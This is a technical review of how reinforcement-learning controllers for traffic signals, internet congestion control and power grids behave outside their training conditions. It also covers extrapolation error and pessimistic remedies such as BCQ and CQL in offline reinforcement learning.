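A reading of 14 is common in an ordinary rush hour. If the queue usually cleared soon afterwards in training, the controller is unlikely to have learned to choose a longer green. A monitor that checks only the current reading would not flag the reading either. The controller's reward can also stay flat. Rodrigues and Azevedo, for example, base the reward on the change in squared queue lengths, which is zero when the measured queue does not change.

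An actuated signal also can't detect the queue beyond its detector, but its rule may still produce a better response than the learned controller's. Cars keep crossing the detector without a long gap, so the signal extends the outbound green to its maximum. That maximum may be too short for an evacuation, but an engineer can predict it from the settings. To detect the hidden queue, the operator needs a detector further up the road or a record of how many consecutive cycles the detection zone has been full.

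In *Sim2Signal*, detection zones of 10 to 100 metres caused a larger median loss than random noise or failed detectors. This result fits the example, although Al Rafi and colleagues did not test hidden queues separately. Kwesiga and colleagues gave their controllers counts of all vehicles in the approach lanes, so their tests probably understate the problem at junctions with short detection zones.

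Performance reports that include only completed trips can also hide a failure, because the drivers with the longest waits may still be in the queue. When Luo and colleagues ran the baseline-trained local controller at twice the volume, average waiting time among vehicles that finished their trips was 29% higher than under actuated control. Queueing delay at the junctions, which also includes vehicles that had not finished, was 43% higher.

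Other important information may never reach the detectors. *ReasonLight* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested emergency vehicles and temporary traffic restrictions, neither of which had appeared in the controller's training. It added camera views and a foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model) that could change the controller's proposed phase. This reduced waiting time for emergency vehicles by up to 88.7%. Part of the improvement came from information that the original controller lacked and that more training on the old inputs could not have supplied.

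### Training on more varied traffic

One response to these failures is to train on more varied traffic, and the evidence suggests that this improves performance. Kwesiga and colleagues' model trained on three traffic patterns did nearly as well on pattern A as a model trained only on that pattern, and it was more reliable on new patterns. The main drawback was longer training, with performance levelling off after about 1,250 simulated hours, compared with fewer than 500 for the single-pattern model.

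Training has to include ordinary traffic as well as extremes. In tests by Luo and colleagues, the local controller trained only at doubled volume caused 3% more delay than actuated control when both ran at the baseline volume.

Random variation during training also does not always help. Al Rafi and colleagues found that it helped consistently when the signal equipment restricted which phase could come next, but when sensors or driving behaviour changed, no method they tested helped on every network and setting. With failed detectors, even the best method for a given case often performed worse than making no correction. Methods that estimated what had changed, such as the true vehicle count behind a noisy reading, generally recovered more of the lost performance than methods designed to make the controller insensitive to the change.

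Even when varied training works, it does not show the operator which conditions the controller cannot handle. On pattern D, the single-pattern model produced the same kind of output as on pattern A, a probability for each pair of phases. The filter ensured that the model's choice was permitted but did not check whether it was good.

The pattern differences in the paper cannot serve as an alarm on their own. Kwesiga and colleagues calculated them from complete origin-destination tables, which the controller never receives. An operator could estimate such a table from traffic counts, but would still need to know how large a difference is dangerous. Three test patterns are too few to establish that. More training scenarios can widen the range of traffic the controller handles, but the operator still needs a separate way to tell when traffic is outside that range.

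## Network congestion control outside its training conditions

Congestion control is the software that decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet. It can measure what happens to the computer's own packets, but not how much other computers on the same path are sending. Sending too slowly wastes capacity, while sending too fast builds queues, causes packet loss and can leave other senders with little capacity.

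The *round-trip time* (RTT) is the time between sending a packet and receiving its acknowledgement, and the *base* RTT is that time when there are no queues. The *bottleneck* is the link with the least capacity on the path. Packets that reach it faster than it can forward them wait in a *buffer*, and the router drops any that arrive when the buffer is full. The *bandwidth-delay product* (BDP) is the amount of data in transit that keeps the bottleneck busy without forming a queue. For a bottleneck of 100 Mbit/s and a base RTT of 40 ms, it is

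$$100\ \text{Mbit/s}\times 0.04\ \text{s}=4\ \text{Mbit}=500\ \text{kB}$$

Most controllers set a *congestion window*, the maximum amount of data that can await acknowledgement at once. On this path, a lone sender with a window of 250 kB uses half the link, and one with 500 kB fills it. At 750 kB, the extra 250 kB sits in the buffer and adds 20 ms to the RTT. Two senders fill the link whether their windows are 250 kB each or 475 kB and 25 kB.

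Most congestion controllers today follow hand-written rules. Cubic, the default in many operating systems, raises its window until a packet is lost, then cuts the window. BBR, now in its third version (BBRv3), estimates the bottleneck's capacity and the base round-trip time, and sets its sending rate to match.

### Orca, Sage and Astraea

Orca keeps Cubic and adds a neural network on top. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *C3*, explain that Cubic adjusts the window with every acknowledgement, while the network periodically outputs a number $a$ between −1 and 1 that rescales it:

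$$\text{window}=2^{2a}\times\text{window}_{\text{Cubic}}$$

The neural network can cut Cubic's window to a quarter or quadruple it. Its reward rises with throughput and falls with packet loss and queueing delay.

Sage learns from logs of hand-designed controllers in the Linux kernel, including Cubic and an earlier version of BBR, according to *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis, 2025). Some logs contain a single flow (one sender's stream of data) under changing conditions. Others are meant to teach Sage to share a link with Cubic, and part of the reward scores how fairly each logged controller shared it.

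Astraea trains on an emulated link that two to five flows share, each under a copy of the same neural network. Liao, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control*, designed it because earlier learned controllers trained on one flow at a time and had no direct reason to share. Astraea's reward includes a penalty for unequal shares. If $x_i$ is the recent average throughput of flow $i$ and $\bar{x}$ is the mean over all $n$ flows, the penalty is

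$$R_{\text{fair}}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}{n\left(\sum_i x_i\right)^2}}$$

For two flows on a full 100 Mbit/s link, this value is 0 when each gets 50 Mbit/s, 0.1 when they get 60 and 40, and 0.5 when one gets everything. Computing it requires every flow's throughput, which the training program has. In service, each copy of Astraea receives only its own flow's statistics, such as throughput, loss, and the ratio of its current RTT to the lowest RTT so far.

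The training links had base round-trip times of 10 to 140 ms and buffers of 0.1 to 16 times a reference size. Liao and colleagues list bandwidths of 40 to 160 Mbit/s, but Mazilu and colleagues give an upper limit of 100 Mbit/s.

### Fairness beyond the trained delays

Zhang, Cui and colleagues had already warned in *DeepCC* (2021) that controllers trained in advance may fail in networks unlike those in training. Mazilu and colleagues tested this using the trained models published by the designers of Orca, Sage and Astraea. They analysed 6,270 flows over 404 hours on an emulated network, which runs real networking software over artificial links. The hand-designed baselines were Cubic and BBRv3. The study also included Vivace, which learns while it runs by trying slightly higher and lower rates.

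In the main fairness test, two flows using the same controller shared a 100 Mbit/s bottleneck. The second flow started a quarter of the way through the first one's run, and the researchers compared the two flows' *goodput* (useful data delivered per second) over the last 500 round trips. They repeated the test five times for each setting, with buffers of 0.2, 1 and 4 times the bandwidth-delay product (BDP).

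Two Astraea flows divided the link almost equally when their base RTTs were within the training range, but less equally when both had base RTTs of 160 to 200 ms. In a test with four flows at 200 ms, the flows quickly settled at steady rates, but the first took far more than its share from those that joined later. Fairness also fell at bandwidths outside the training range. Han and colleagues (2025), who designed a competing controller called Jury, independently found that Astraea's fairness broke down at 350 Mbit/s.

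Liao and colleagues had reported nearly perfect fairness between flows within the training range. Mazilu and colleagues found somewhat less fairness, and noticed that the published test configuration enabled fair queueing, in which the router itself divides the link among flows. They suspect that this improved the original results but could not confirm it.

Orca was unfair even at moderate delays. With a buffer of one bandwidth-delay product, one Orca flow consistently got more than twice the throughput of the other. If Orca trained on one flow at a time, as Liao and colleagues imply in their account of earlier systems, then competing with any other flow is outside its training conditions, whatever the bandwidth and delay.

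### Small buffers and Cubic competitors

New controllers have to share the internet with Cubic, so Mazilu and colleagues also ran one flow of each type against a growing number of Cubic flows, at 100 Mbit/s and a base RTT of 30 ms. With a buffer of 0.2 BDP, smaller than any in Sage's training, the Sage flow's goodput ranged from 1 to 100 times that of the average Cubic flow. With buffers inside its training range, Sage shared more fairly and varied much less, though it still became more aggressive as Cubic flows were added. Mazilu and colleagues suspect this is because its training included only two Cubic flows.

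Buffer size can also change which flow gets the larger share of the link. Against a single Cubic flow, Sage got less than half of the link when the buffer was within the range Sage was trained on, but usually got more than Cubic when the buffer was smaller than that.

Astraea got at least ten times the goodput of the average Cubic flow in the small-buffer test, even though the bandwidth, delay and buffer were all within its training ranges. This is probably because it trained against copies of itself, which slow down when delay rises, while Cubic slows down only after a loss. The published ranges describe the link but not the competing flows, so an engineer who checked only those ranges would have expected Astraea to share the link fairly.

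Orca's behavior can depend on which flow starts first. On a 100 ms path with a buffer of one BDP, Orca took nearly the whole link from Cubic when it started first but shared fairly when it started second. When Orca starts second, Cubic has already filled the link, so Orca never measures the true base RTT or the full bandwidth. With a buffer of four BDPs, Orca got almost no bandwidth when it started second.

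### When the path becomes longer

Learned controllers can also send too little. Astraea and Orca both use the lowest RTT so far as a baseline and treat anything above it as queueing. If a path with a base RTT of 20 ms switches to a 60 ms route, the RTT becomes three times the recorded minimum even with no queue. A 40 ms queue on the old path would produce the same RTT. The sender should slow down in response to that queue, but after the route change it needs a window three times as large to fill the link.

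When a path's base RTT changes during a run, a learned controller can receive an RTT reading that was common in training but now means something different. Mazilu and colleagues report that none of the three learned controllers they tested had trained on such paths. They ran each controller on a single flow, drawing a new base RTT between 20 and 200 ms and a new bandwidth between 1 and 100 Mbit/s every 10 seconds. Astraea achieved less than half the best possible goodput, and Sage did worst of all. The hand-designed controllers Cubic and BBRv3 followed the changes well.

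Path lengths change routinely in satellite networks. Mazilu, Valentine and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Congestion Control in LEO Satellite Networks*, emulated six long-distance routes over low-orbit satellites. Astraea used between 44 and 79% of the available bandwidth, compared with 90 to 92% for BBRv3. Its average delay was at most 6% above the base RTT because the queues were almost always empty. A monitor that checked only delay would have rated Astraea among the best controllers in the study.

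### Where the learned controllers do well

When one flow had a base RTT of 20 ms and the other had 160 to 200 ms, Astraea shared the link almost equally between them, and more fairly than any other controller tested. The satellite study found the same. Mazilu and colleagues attribute this to a fairness reward that ignores RTT and to Astraea's fixed interval between decisions, which gives short and long paths equally frequent updates. Sage also performed reasonably well with four flows at 200 ms, outside its training range, and its flows behaved much like those of Cubic, one of the controllers that produced its training logs.

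Learned controllers also tolerate packet loss unrelated to congestion, such as loss on a poor radio link. Mazilu and colleagues randomly dropped up to 5% of packets while also varying the bandwidth. Cubic repeatedly cut its rate because it treats every loss as congestion. BBRv3's rate also collapsed, because it stops looking for more bandwidth when loss exceeds 2%. Orca, Sage and Astraea were largely unaffected by the loss but adapted poorly to the changes in bandwidth.

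Cubic and BBRv3 can be very unfair as well. Cubic favors flows with short RTTs, and in the satellite study one Cubic flow often got about twice as much throughput as another with a different RTT. With a buffer of one BDP, a BBRv3 flow with a long RTT could starve one with a short RTT. With large buffers, if a second BBRv3 flow started just after the first had briefly slowed down to measure the base RTT, the second could underestimate the bandwidth and never reach its fair share. *"Solving" Congestion Control*, a research page from the University of Texas at Austin, describes a theorem showing that every controller designed so far to keep delay within a bound can starve a sender on paths common on the internet.

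Unfairness is therefore not unique to the learned controllers. But researchers could trace BBRv3's failures to specific rules, such as the 2% threshold, while Mazilu and colleagues often offer only plausible explanations for the learned controllers' failures.

### A full link and a starved sender

Suppose two Astraea flows share a 100 Mbit/s link with a base RTT of 180 ms, and one gets 95 Mbit/s while the other gets 5. The link is fully used, and if the queue is short, delay and loss are low too. A network operator who monitors only utilization, delay and loss therefore has no reason to investigate. Mazilu and colleagues found a similar result at 200 ms, where Astraea kept delay low but divided the link very unequally with four flows and the two larger buffers.

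The dominant flow's controller cannot detect the problem either, because its throughput is close to the highest it has measured and its RTT is close to the lowest. It would get nearly the same readings if it were alone on a 95 Mbit/s link, where using all the capacity would be correct. The penalty for unequal shares applied only in training, so nothing in service measures the throughput the other sender loses. The other sender measures a low rate, but a slow link could also cause that. To find the problem, the operator has to compare the throughput of individual flows.

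An engineer could add an alarm for this case, because the lowest RTT so far is one of Astraea's inputs and 180 ms is above the training limit of 140 ms. But the alarm would also sound when only one flow is beyond the limit, a case in which Astraea remained fair. Even this check is difficult for Sage, because a sender cannot directly measure the buffer in a distant router.

### Training towards stated properties

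Some researchers search automatically for network conditions that make a controller fail, and others have tested uncertainty alarms in video streaming. *Canopy* instead rewards the controller during training for behavior that a program can verify. Yang and colleagues published the first version as *C3*, which they built on Orca. They had found that random errors of up to 5% in Orca's delay readings could reduce link use by as much as 18%. Orca also sometimes held its window below 50 packets when delay was low and Cubic's proposed window was more than 100.

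They defined two properties that a controller should satisfy. The performance property uses queueing delay on a scale from 0 to 1. The congestion window must not grow if recent delays have all been between 0.75 and 1, and must not shrink if they have all been between 0 and 0.25. The robustness property requires that an error of up to 5% in the delay reading change the window by no more than 1%.

The verifier checks a property by passing a range of delays through the neural network at once and calculating a range that is certain to contain every output. For example, a tiny neural network might compute $a=0.3-0.8d$ from the delay $d$. For all delays between 0.75 and 1, $a$ lies between −0.5 and −0.3, so Orca's formula multiplies Cubic's window by between 0.5 and 0.66. If Cubic proposes a window of 100 packets, the result is between 50 and 66 packets.

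If the previous window was 70 packets, the window cannot grow, and the verifier issues a certificate for that step. If it was 60, the window could change by anywhere from −10 to +6 packets, so certification fails. The controller still receives a partial score of 10/16, the share of the range that satisfies the property. Training adds this score to Orca's usual reward so that the controller can improve gradually. In a full-sized network, the calculated range is usually wider than the true one, so a certificate proves that the property holds for that step, but a failed certification does not prove that the controller would violate it.

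Yang and colleagues tested the controllers on 18 synthetic and four real records of changing bandwidth. The new controller was fully certified for the performance property on 50 to 71% of time steps, depending on the records, the buffer and which half of the property they checked. These shares were 1.8 to 6.5 times Orca's. For robustness, the new controller was fully certified on 44 to 70% of time steps, compared with less than 5% for Orca. Ordinary training had made Orca comply less with the performance property even as its reward improved.

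Network performance also improved in most respects. The 95th-percentile delay was 7 to 38% lower than Orca's with small buffers and 29 to 78% lower with large ones. Errors in the delay readings now reduced link use by at most 2%. The main drawbacks were training at about a fifth of Orca's speed and 7.5% lower link use on highly variable links with large buffers.

Each certificate covers one decision and holds for every delay in the stated range, but only with throughput, loss and the other inputs fixed at their current values. The performance property does not constrain the controller when delay is between 0.25 and 0.75. An operator could treat each missing certificate as a warning, but at these rates the warning would be on for 29 to 50% of time steps.

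A certified controller can also perform badly if the certified properties are wrong or incomplete. If the controller calculates queueing delay from the lowest RTT so far, it counts the added delay of a switch to a longer path as queueing. The performance property then rules out the larger window that the new path needs, so a certified controller would not use it. Neither property covers other senders, so a controller could satisfy both at every step and still starve a competing sender. A guarantee of fairness would have to cover a sequence of decisions and include a model of how the rest of the network responds, which the first version does not support.

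## Power-grid controllers under new loads, outages and topologies

A power grid has to supply as much electricity as its customers use at every moment, without overloading its lines. Transmission networks carry electricity over long distances at high voltage, and distribution networks deliver it to homes and businesses at lower voltage. Researchers have trained controllers for topology control, redispatch and voltage control on these networks.

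*Topology control* reroutes power by switching connections in substations, where each line, generator and load connects to one of two metal bars called busbars. Moving a line to the other busbar, or disconnecting it, changes the paths the current can take. According to *RL2Grid*, this is almost free because the operator only has to flip a switch remotely. *Redispatch* changes how much power each station produces, which costs more because it can require extra fuel and compensation for the stations' owners. *Voltage control* keeps the voltage close to its nominal value, typically within 5%, according to *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026). It uses equipment such as capacitor banks, batteries and the inverters that connect solar panels to the grid.

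### How an outage can change the right action

Electricity spreads over every available path, and more of it takes the paths with lower impedance (opposition to alternating current). Suppose a distant power station supplies a town with 120 MW over three lines. Line A has half the impedance of B or C, so it carries as much as the other two together. A can safely carry 50 MW, and B and C 70 MW each.

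| Lines in service | Flow on A (limit 50) | Flow on B (limit 70) | Flow on C (limit 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| B and C | – | 60 | 60 |
| A and B | 80 | 40 | – |
| B only | – | 120 | – |

With all three lines in service, A is overloaded, and the cheapest remedy is to switch it off. A controller could learn to do this from many hot afternoons. But if a storm has already brought down C, switching off A puts 120 MW on B. B then disconnects and the town loses power. Generating at least 45 MW near the town would be a safe response, because it would reduce the flow on A to 50 MW or less.

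Control-room operators know that C is out of service but may not know that the controller never trained on that outage. An overload alarm on B would sound only after the switch.

Training cannot include every such case. The largest grids in RL2Grid have 186 lines, so there are 186 possible single-line outages and 17,205 possible pairs. Switching adds many more states. A substation with seven connected elements has $2^7=128$ arrangements, or 64 if mirror images count once, and RL2Grid treats 55 of these as possible actions. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2021) estimates that a grid with 36 substations and 59 lines has about $1.9\times10^{21}$ topologies. Most of these are useless in practice, but loads and generation also vary within each usable one.

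### Standard methods on RL2Grid

RL2Grid contains 39 tasks, 32 for switching and seven for redispatch, on seven simulated grids. Each run covers up to a month in five-minute steps, and ends early if the grid fails to meet demand or splits into disconnected parts. Some grids have planned maintenance, and others also lose lines at random without notice.

The benchmark includes two rules based on operators' practice. The idle rule leaves the grid alone while every line is below 95% of its capacity. The recovery rule uses these quiet periods to restore the original topology, one substation at a time. With either rule, the learned controller acts only when a line is near or above its limit, so any wrong action comes when the grid has little margin left.

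The table shows the average share of the month that the grid survived under PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The controller could choose from 50 switching actions.

| Simulated grid | PPO alone | With idle rule | With recovery rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, maintenance | 74% | 99% | 97% |
| 36 substations, maintenance and random outages | 6% | 17% | 29% |
| 118 substations, maintenance | 7% | 13% | 18% |
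| 118 substations, maintenance, random outages and batteries | 4% | 18% | 28% |

On the larger grids, even the best result was survival for less than nine days of the month. Two other learning methods never survived more than 27% of the month on those grids, and controllers that used only redispatch survived at most 25% of the month on any grid.

These scores come from the last 500 episodes of training, not from a separate test on unfamiliar states. They show that standard methods perform poorly on large grids even under training conditions. The researchers stopped every training run after 48 hours, so longer training might have produced better controllers.

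RL2Grid also has versions of the switching tasks that count unmet demand, disconnected areas or line overloads as safety violations. A form of PPO that penalises these violations during training did poorly even on the smallest grid and had more severe overloads than ordinary PPO.

### Training against a hostile opponent

In 2021, Pan, Lee and colleagues trained a program to cause blackouts by disconnecting power lines. Its targets included controllers that had won *Learning to Run a Power Network*, a series of competitions built on the same simulator as RL2Grid. Unlike the false readings in Chen and colleagues' attacks, these outages changed the simulated grid itself.

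The adversary earned a reward for lowering the controller's score. It could disconnect a line at most once every 50 steps (about four hours) and could attack only about a sixth of the lines. The researchers excluded lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout.

They then trained one winning controller, KAIST, for 100 rounds on ordinary scenarios and for another 100 while an adversary disconnected lines. The table gives the average time before a blackout on the 36-substation grid, converted from simulation steps. Each test lasted up to 72 hours, and the figures are from the worst of three evaluations.

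| Outages during the extra training | No attack | Random outages | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Random | 62 hours | 9 hours | 2 hours |
| Chosen by the trained adversary | 72 hours | 26 hours | 28 hours |

Training with random outages helped little. Training with the adversary's outages worked much better, even when the test outages were random. The choice of training outages can therefore matter more than including outages at all. The retrained controller still failed well before the end of the test in both attack conditions.

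A good score in ordinary conditions was also a poor guide to performance during outages. In a separate comparison, KAIST lasted 66 hours without attacks, while NANYANG, a third-place competition entry, lasted 38. Against an adversary trained on NANYANG, KAIST lasted 10 hours and NANYANG 16.

The random outages are a better guide than the adversary's attacks to how the controller would handle accidents. The adversary stayed fixed while the controller retrained, so a new adversary might find new weaknesses. The experiment also didn't test a conventional controller on the same outages, so some of the blackouts may have been hard for any controller to avoid.

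### Outages missing from the training data

In *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025) trained neural networks to copy a conventional search that simulates candidate switching actions and picks the best. The strongest version of the search, called N-1, picks the action that gives the lowest peak line loading after the worst single-line failure. It took 4.7 seconds per decision on a 14-substation grid, while the networks took less than 0.004 seconds. Speed is the main reason to want a learned controller, because the search becomes impractical on large grids.

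The researchers trained on data from the full grid and six single-line outages, and held back outages of two other lines for testing. They compared two main designs. A fully connected network receives all measurements as one fixed list, in which a disconnected line appears as zeros. A graph network passes information between connected elements, so an outage changes the structure of its calculation as well as its inputs.

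The fully connected network chose the same action as the search in 77% of test cases from the training configurations, but in 35% of cases with the unseen outages. For the better of two graph networks, agreement fell from 79% to 65%. The difference was much smaller when the controllers operated the simulated grid. The table shows the share of simulated days that each controller completed without a grid failure, with random outages of the lines in each group.

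| Controller | Outages included in training | Unseen outages |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 46.6% | 54.2% |
| N-1 search | 92.4% | 93.1% |
| Fully connected network | 86.3% | 83.7% |
| Graph network | 87.8% | 88.0% |
| Graph network trained on the unseen outages | – | 92.7% |

The unseen outages were easier, since even taking no action worked more often, so the gap to the N-1 search is a fairer measure. This gap grew from 6.1 to 9.3 percentage points for the fully connected network, but only from 4.6 to 5.1 points for the graph network. A graph network trained on these outages came within 0.4 points of the search, so most of the graph network's gap probably came from missing training data.

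De Jong and colleagues suggest that the fall in accuracy did less damage than expected because several actions often work. This also makes a single action hard to judge, since one that differs from the search's choice may be harmless. They also observed that one wrong action occasionally caused the networks to fail a day, and that simulating each action before using it prevented some of these failures.

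The survey *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Power Grids* (2024) also finds graph networks more effective than fully connected networks on unseen topologies and different grid sizes. *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) reports that a graph network made accurate predictions for most single outages without training on them, and describes a method that trains on a few high-impact outages to cover the rest. That model predicts optimal grid settings but does not control a grid.

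### Higher demand, lower line limits and more solar power

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PowerZooJax*, tested changes in load and line capacity instead of outages. On a simulated transmission grid, a learned controller decided which of 54 generators to run and influenced how much each produced, while a conventional solver calculated the final outputs. One version was trained only to reduce cost, and another was also penalized for overloaded lines and too little reserve generation.

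The researchers compared both with two simple rules. One switched on generators from cheapest to most expensive until they covered demand plus a reserve, and the other kept every generator on. The table gives the share of half-hour steps with an overloaded line.

| Controller | Ordinary test | Line limits cut to 85% | Demand raised by 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, cost only | 35.5% | 49.3% | 41.2% |
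| Learned, with penalties | 5.9% | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| Cheapest generators first | 12.4% | 33.7% | 16.8% |
| All generators on | 3.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

The penalties helped here, unlike in RL2Grid. But when line limits fell, the penalised controller's overload rate rose to 2.6 times its ordinary level. Its cost stayed at £3.50 million a day and it never ran short of reserve, so an operator watching only those two figures would have missed the increase in overloads.

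The rules also did worse under stress, and the cheapest-first rule had more overloads than the penalised controller in every test. Keeping every generator on was safer but cost about 24% more than the penalised controller in the ordinary test. Neither rule is an optimiser, so the results do not show how much worse a good conventional method would have done under stress.

Learned voltage control held up better. Pan, Liu and colleagues placed 12 batteries, solar inverters and flexible loads on a simulated distribution network and narrowed the permitted voltage band from 6% to 4% either side of nominal. With the best learned controllers, voltage left the band in 4.9 of the day's 48 half-hour steps, compared with 6.0 for droop control, a conventional rule that responds to voltage, and 8.7 with no control. A learned controller with safety penalties did worse than droop control, at 7.9 steps.

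They also doubled the solar capacity, but this was a weak test of how the controllers would handle more renewable power. Extra solar generation can push voltage too high, but in these simulations the voltage never rose above its nominal value.

### Evidence from working grids

All of these results come from simulations, mostly of small or synthetic grids, so their blackout rates cannot be used as estimates of real ones. RL2Grid uses synthetic demand and generation data, and its developers note that real transmission systems can have hundreds or thousands of buses (connection points). They also note that the simulator disconnects a line after a sustained overload, whereas real operators do everything they can to prevent overheating.

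Grid operators can use topology control without a learned controller. The Dutch operator TenneT has a tool, GridOptions, that suggests switching strategies for the next day. De Jong and colleagues, two of whom work for TenneT, report that simple strategies from the tool could reduce line congestion by 10 to 20%. GridOptions uses load-flow calculations, covers only eight substations and leaves the switching to people. Its developers have proposed using machine learning to speed it up.

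The lockdowns of 2020 abruptly changed electricity use. Offices, schools and factories closed within days, and demand-forecasting models fitted to earlier years had no comparable period in their data. An operator can detect a large forecasting error within hours by comparing the forecast with actual demand. A controller's error is harder to detect because its action changes the grid, and the operator never observes what a different action would have done.

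There is no public record of how learned controllers behave on working grids during rare states, such as a heatwave with two lines out of service. A useful record would include the measurements the controller received, its command, the time of any alarm, and the action a conventional optimiser would have chosen in the same state. Without such records, the simulations can show how learned grid controllers fail, but not how often they would fail in service.

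## Extrapolation error and pessimism when learning from logged data

Trial and error on live equipment is slow and risky. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) lists breaches of service requirements and unsafe temperatures among the risks of applying a policy learned online. Meta trained its controller in a simulator instead, but a good simulator is not always available. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that simulations of server rooms are hard to calibrate and still differ from the real room. Most plants have years of operating records, and *offline* reinforcement learning trains a controller on those records alone.

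Logs can cover very little of what the equipment can do. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (Chan, Evripidou and colleagues, 2026) used logs of 100 start-ups of a simulated chemical reactor under PID control. The controller could set the coolant anywhere from 280 to 400 K, but in all 100 runs the coolant stayed between 340.1 and 344.4 K, less than 4% of that range. A program that learns from these logs may have to estimate the value of setting the coolant to 300 K.

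### How the error arises and spreads

Training moves each estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards the target $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$. When the training data come from a log, the maximum still covers every action possible in the next state $s'$, so the network extrapolates the values of actions that nobody took there.

Write each estimate as the true value plus an error $\varepsilon$. Even if the errors average zero,

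$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'}\left(Q(s',a')+\varepsilon_{a'}\right)\right]\ \ge\ \max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

because the maximum tends to land on an action whose error is positive. The inflated number then enters the target for $a$, the logged action that led to $s'$. Later training steps copy it into the estimates for whatever came before $s$.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup named this *extrapolation error* in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018). A program with access to the plant would eventually correct the error by trying the overrated action and getting a poor reward, but a program learning from a fixed log can't try the action. They add two other causes. The log may contain too few samples to reflect the odds of a random outcome, and training puts more weight on accuracy for the actions most common in the log, which may not be the ones the new policy chooses.

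In a test on a simulated one-legged robot, two copies of a standard learning program trained on identical data, but only one of them controlled the robot while the data accumulated. The other did much worse in every trial. In another test, the program trained on a million steps from a controller that already performed well. It soon chose actions that the controller would not have taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. At least for that learning method, then, training on a log of good decisions does not prevent this failure.

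### An example in which all actions are equal

Suppose every action in some state has a true value of 10. Five actions appear in the log, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Another 100 actions never appear, and their errors have a standard deviation of 5. The largest of five standard normal draws averages 1.163, and the largest of 100 averages 2.508. The best logged estimate averages $10+1.163\times0.5\approx10.58$, and the best unlogged one averages $10+2.508\times5=22.54$.

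| Score | Best of 5 logged actions | Best of 100 unlogged actions |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate alone | 10.6 | 22.5 |
| Estimate minus twice the error | 9.6 | 12.5 |
| Estimate minus three times the error | 9.1 | 7.5 |

Without a correction, the program almost always picks an unlogged action and overestimates its value by more than a factor of two. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the target for the preceding action is too high by $0.9\times12.5$, or about 11.3, and the one before that by about 10.2. Those earlier actions are in the log, so a monitor that only counts nearby data would rate their inflated values as reliable.

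Subtracting three times the error fixes the average, but some unlogged action still ranks first in about 22% of such states. The correction must also be larger when there are more candidates. With 10,000 unlogged actions, the highest estimate would average 29.3, and subtracting 15 would leave it well ahead. Real controllers can have far more possible actions than that, though similar actions usually have similar errors, which makes the problem less severe than it would be with independent errors.

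### Staying near the logged actions

Most remedies for extrapolation error are forms of *pessimism*, which scores an action lower the less evidence the data contain about it. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this conservatism and describes it as the field's dominant design principle.

Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), which Fujimoto and colleagues proposed in the same paper, applies the principle most directly by leaving unfamiliar actions out of the comparison. A generative model $G$, trained on the log, proposes actions $a_i$ like those that operators took in similar states. A second network adds a small adjustment $\xi_i$ to each, and the controller takes the adjusted action with the highest value:

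$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_{a_i+\xi_i}\,Q(s,a_i+\xi_i),\qquad a_i\sim G(s)$$

In the example, BCQ would compare only the five logged actions and close variants of them, so the overestimate would be about 0.6 instead of 12.5. Fujimoto and colleagues also proved that a simplified version of BCQ does at least as well as the logged policy from any logged state. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and that outcomes aren't random, and a real plant meets neither condition.

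### Lowering the values of unlogged actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) keeps every action in the comparison but trains the value function to rate unlogged ones lower. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\log\sum_{a}e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\beta}\,Q(s,a)\right]+\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a,s'}\left[\left(Q(s,a)-y\right)^2\right]$$

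Here $y$ is the target, $\beta$ is the policy that produced the log, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty's strength. The logarithm is close to the highest value of any action in the state, so minimizing the loss pushes the highest values down and the values of logged actions up.

Suppose a logged action has an estimated value of 10 and an unlogged action has an estimated value of 12. The penalty lowers the unlogged estimate and raises the logged one, each with a force of $0.88\alpha$. The squared term pulls the logged estimate back towards its target, but no data pull the unlogged estimate back up. If the network can change the two estimates separately, the unlogged estimate therefore keeps falling until it is well below the logged one.

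Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough $\alpha$, CQL's estimate of the average value of the policy's actions in each logged state is very likely no higher than the true average. The estimate for an individual action can still be too high. On several benchmarks, CQL scored two to five times as high as earlier methods.

### Subtracting an estimate of the error

A program can also do what the table does, and subtract a multiple of the estimated error. One way to estimate it is to train an ensemble of $M$ value networks on the same data. *Offline Robot Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Guided Human Expert Sampling* (2022) uses the mean and variance across the ensemble:

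$$\mu=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}Q_i(s,a),\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(Q_i(s,a)-\mu\right)^2$$

The pessimistic score is then $\mu-\kappa\sigma$, with $\kappa$ chosen by the engineer. It works only if the networks' disagreement is about as large as their error. According to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), independently trained value networks differ too little in practice and so understate the uncertainty. If the ensemble in the example gave a $\sigma$ of 2 for the unlogged actions when their true error was 5, subtracting $3\sigma$ would leave the highest-scoring one at 16.5.

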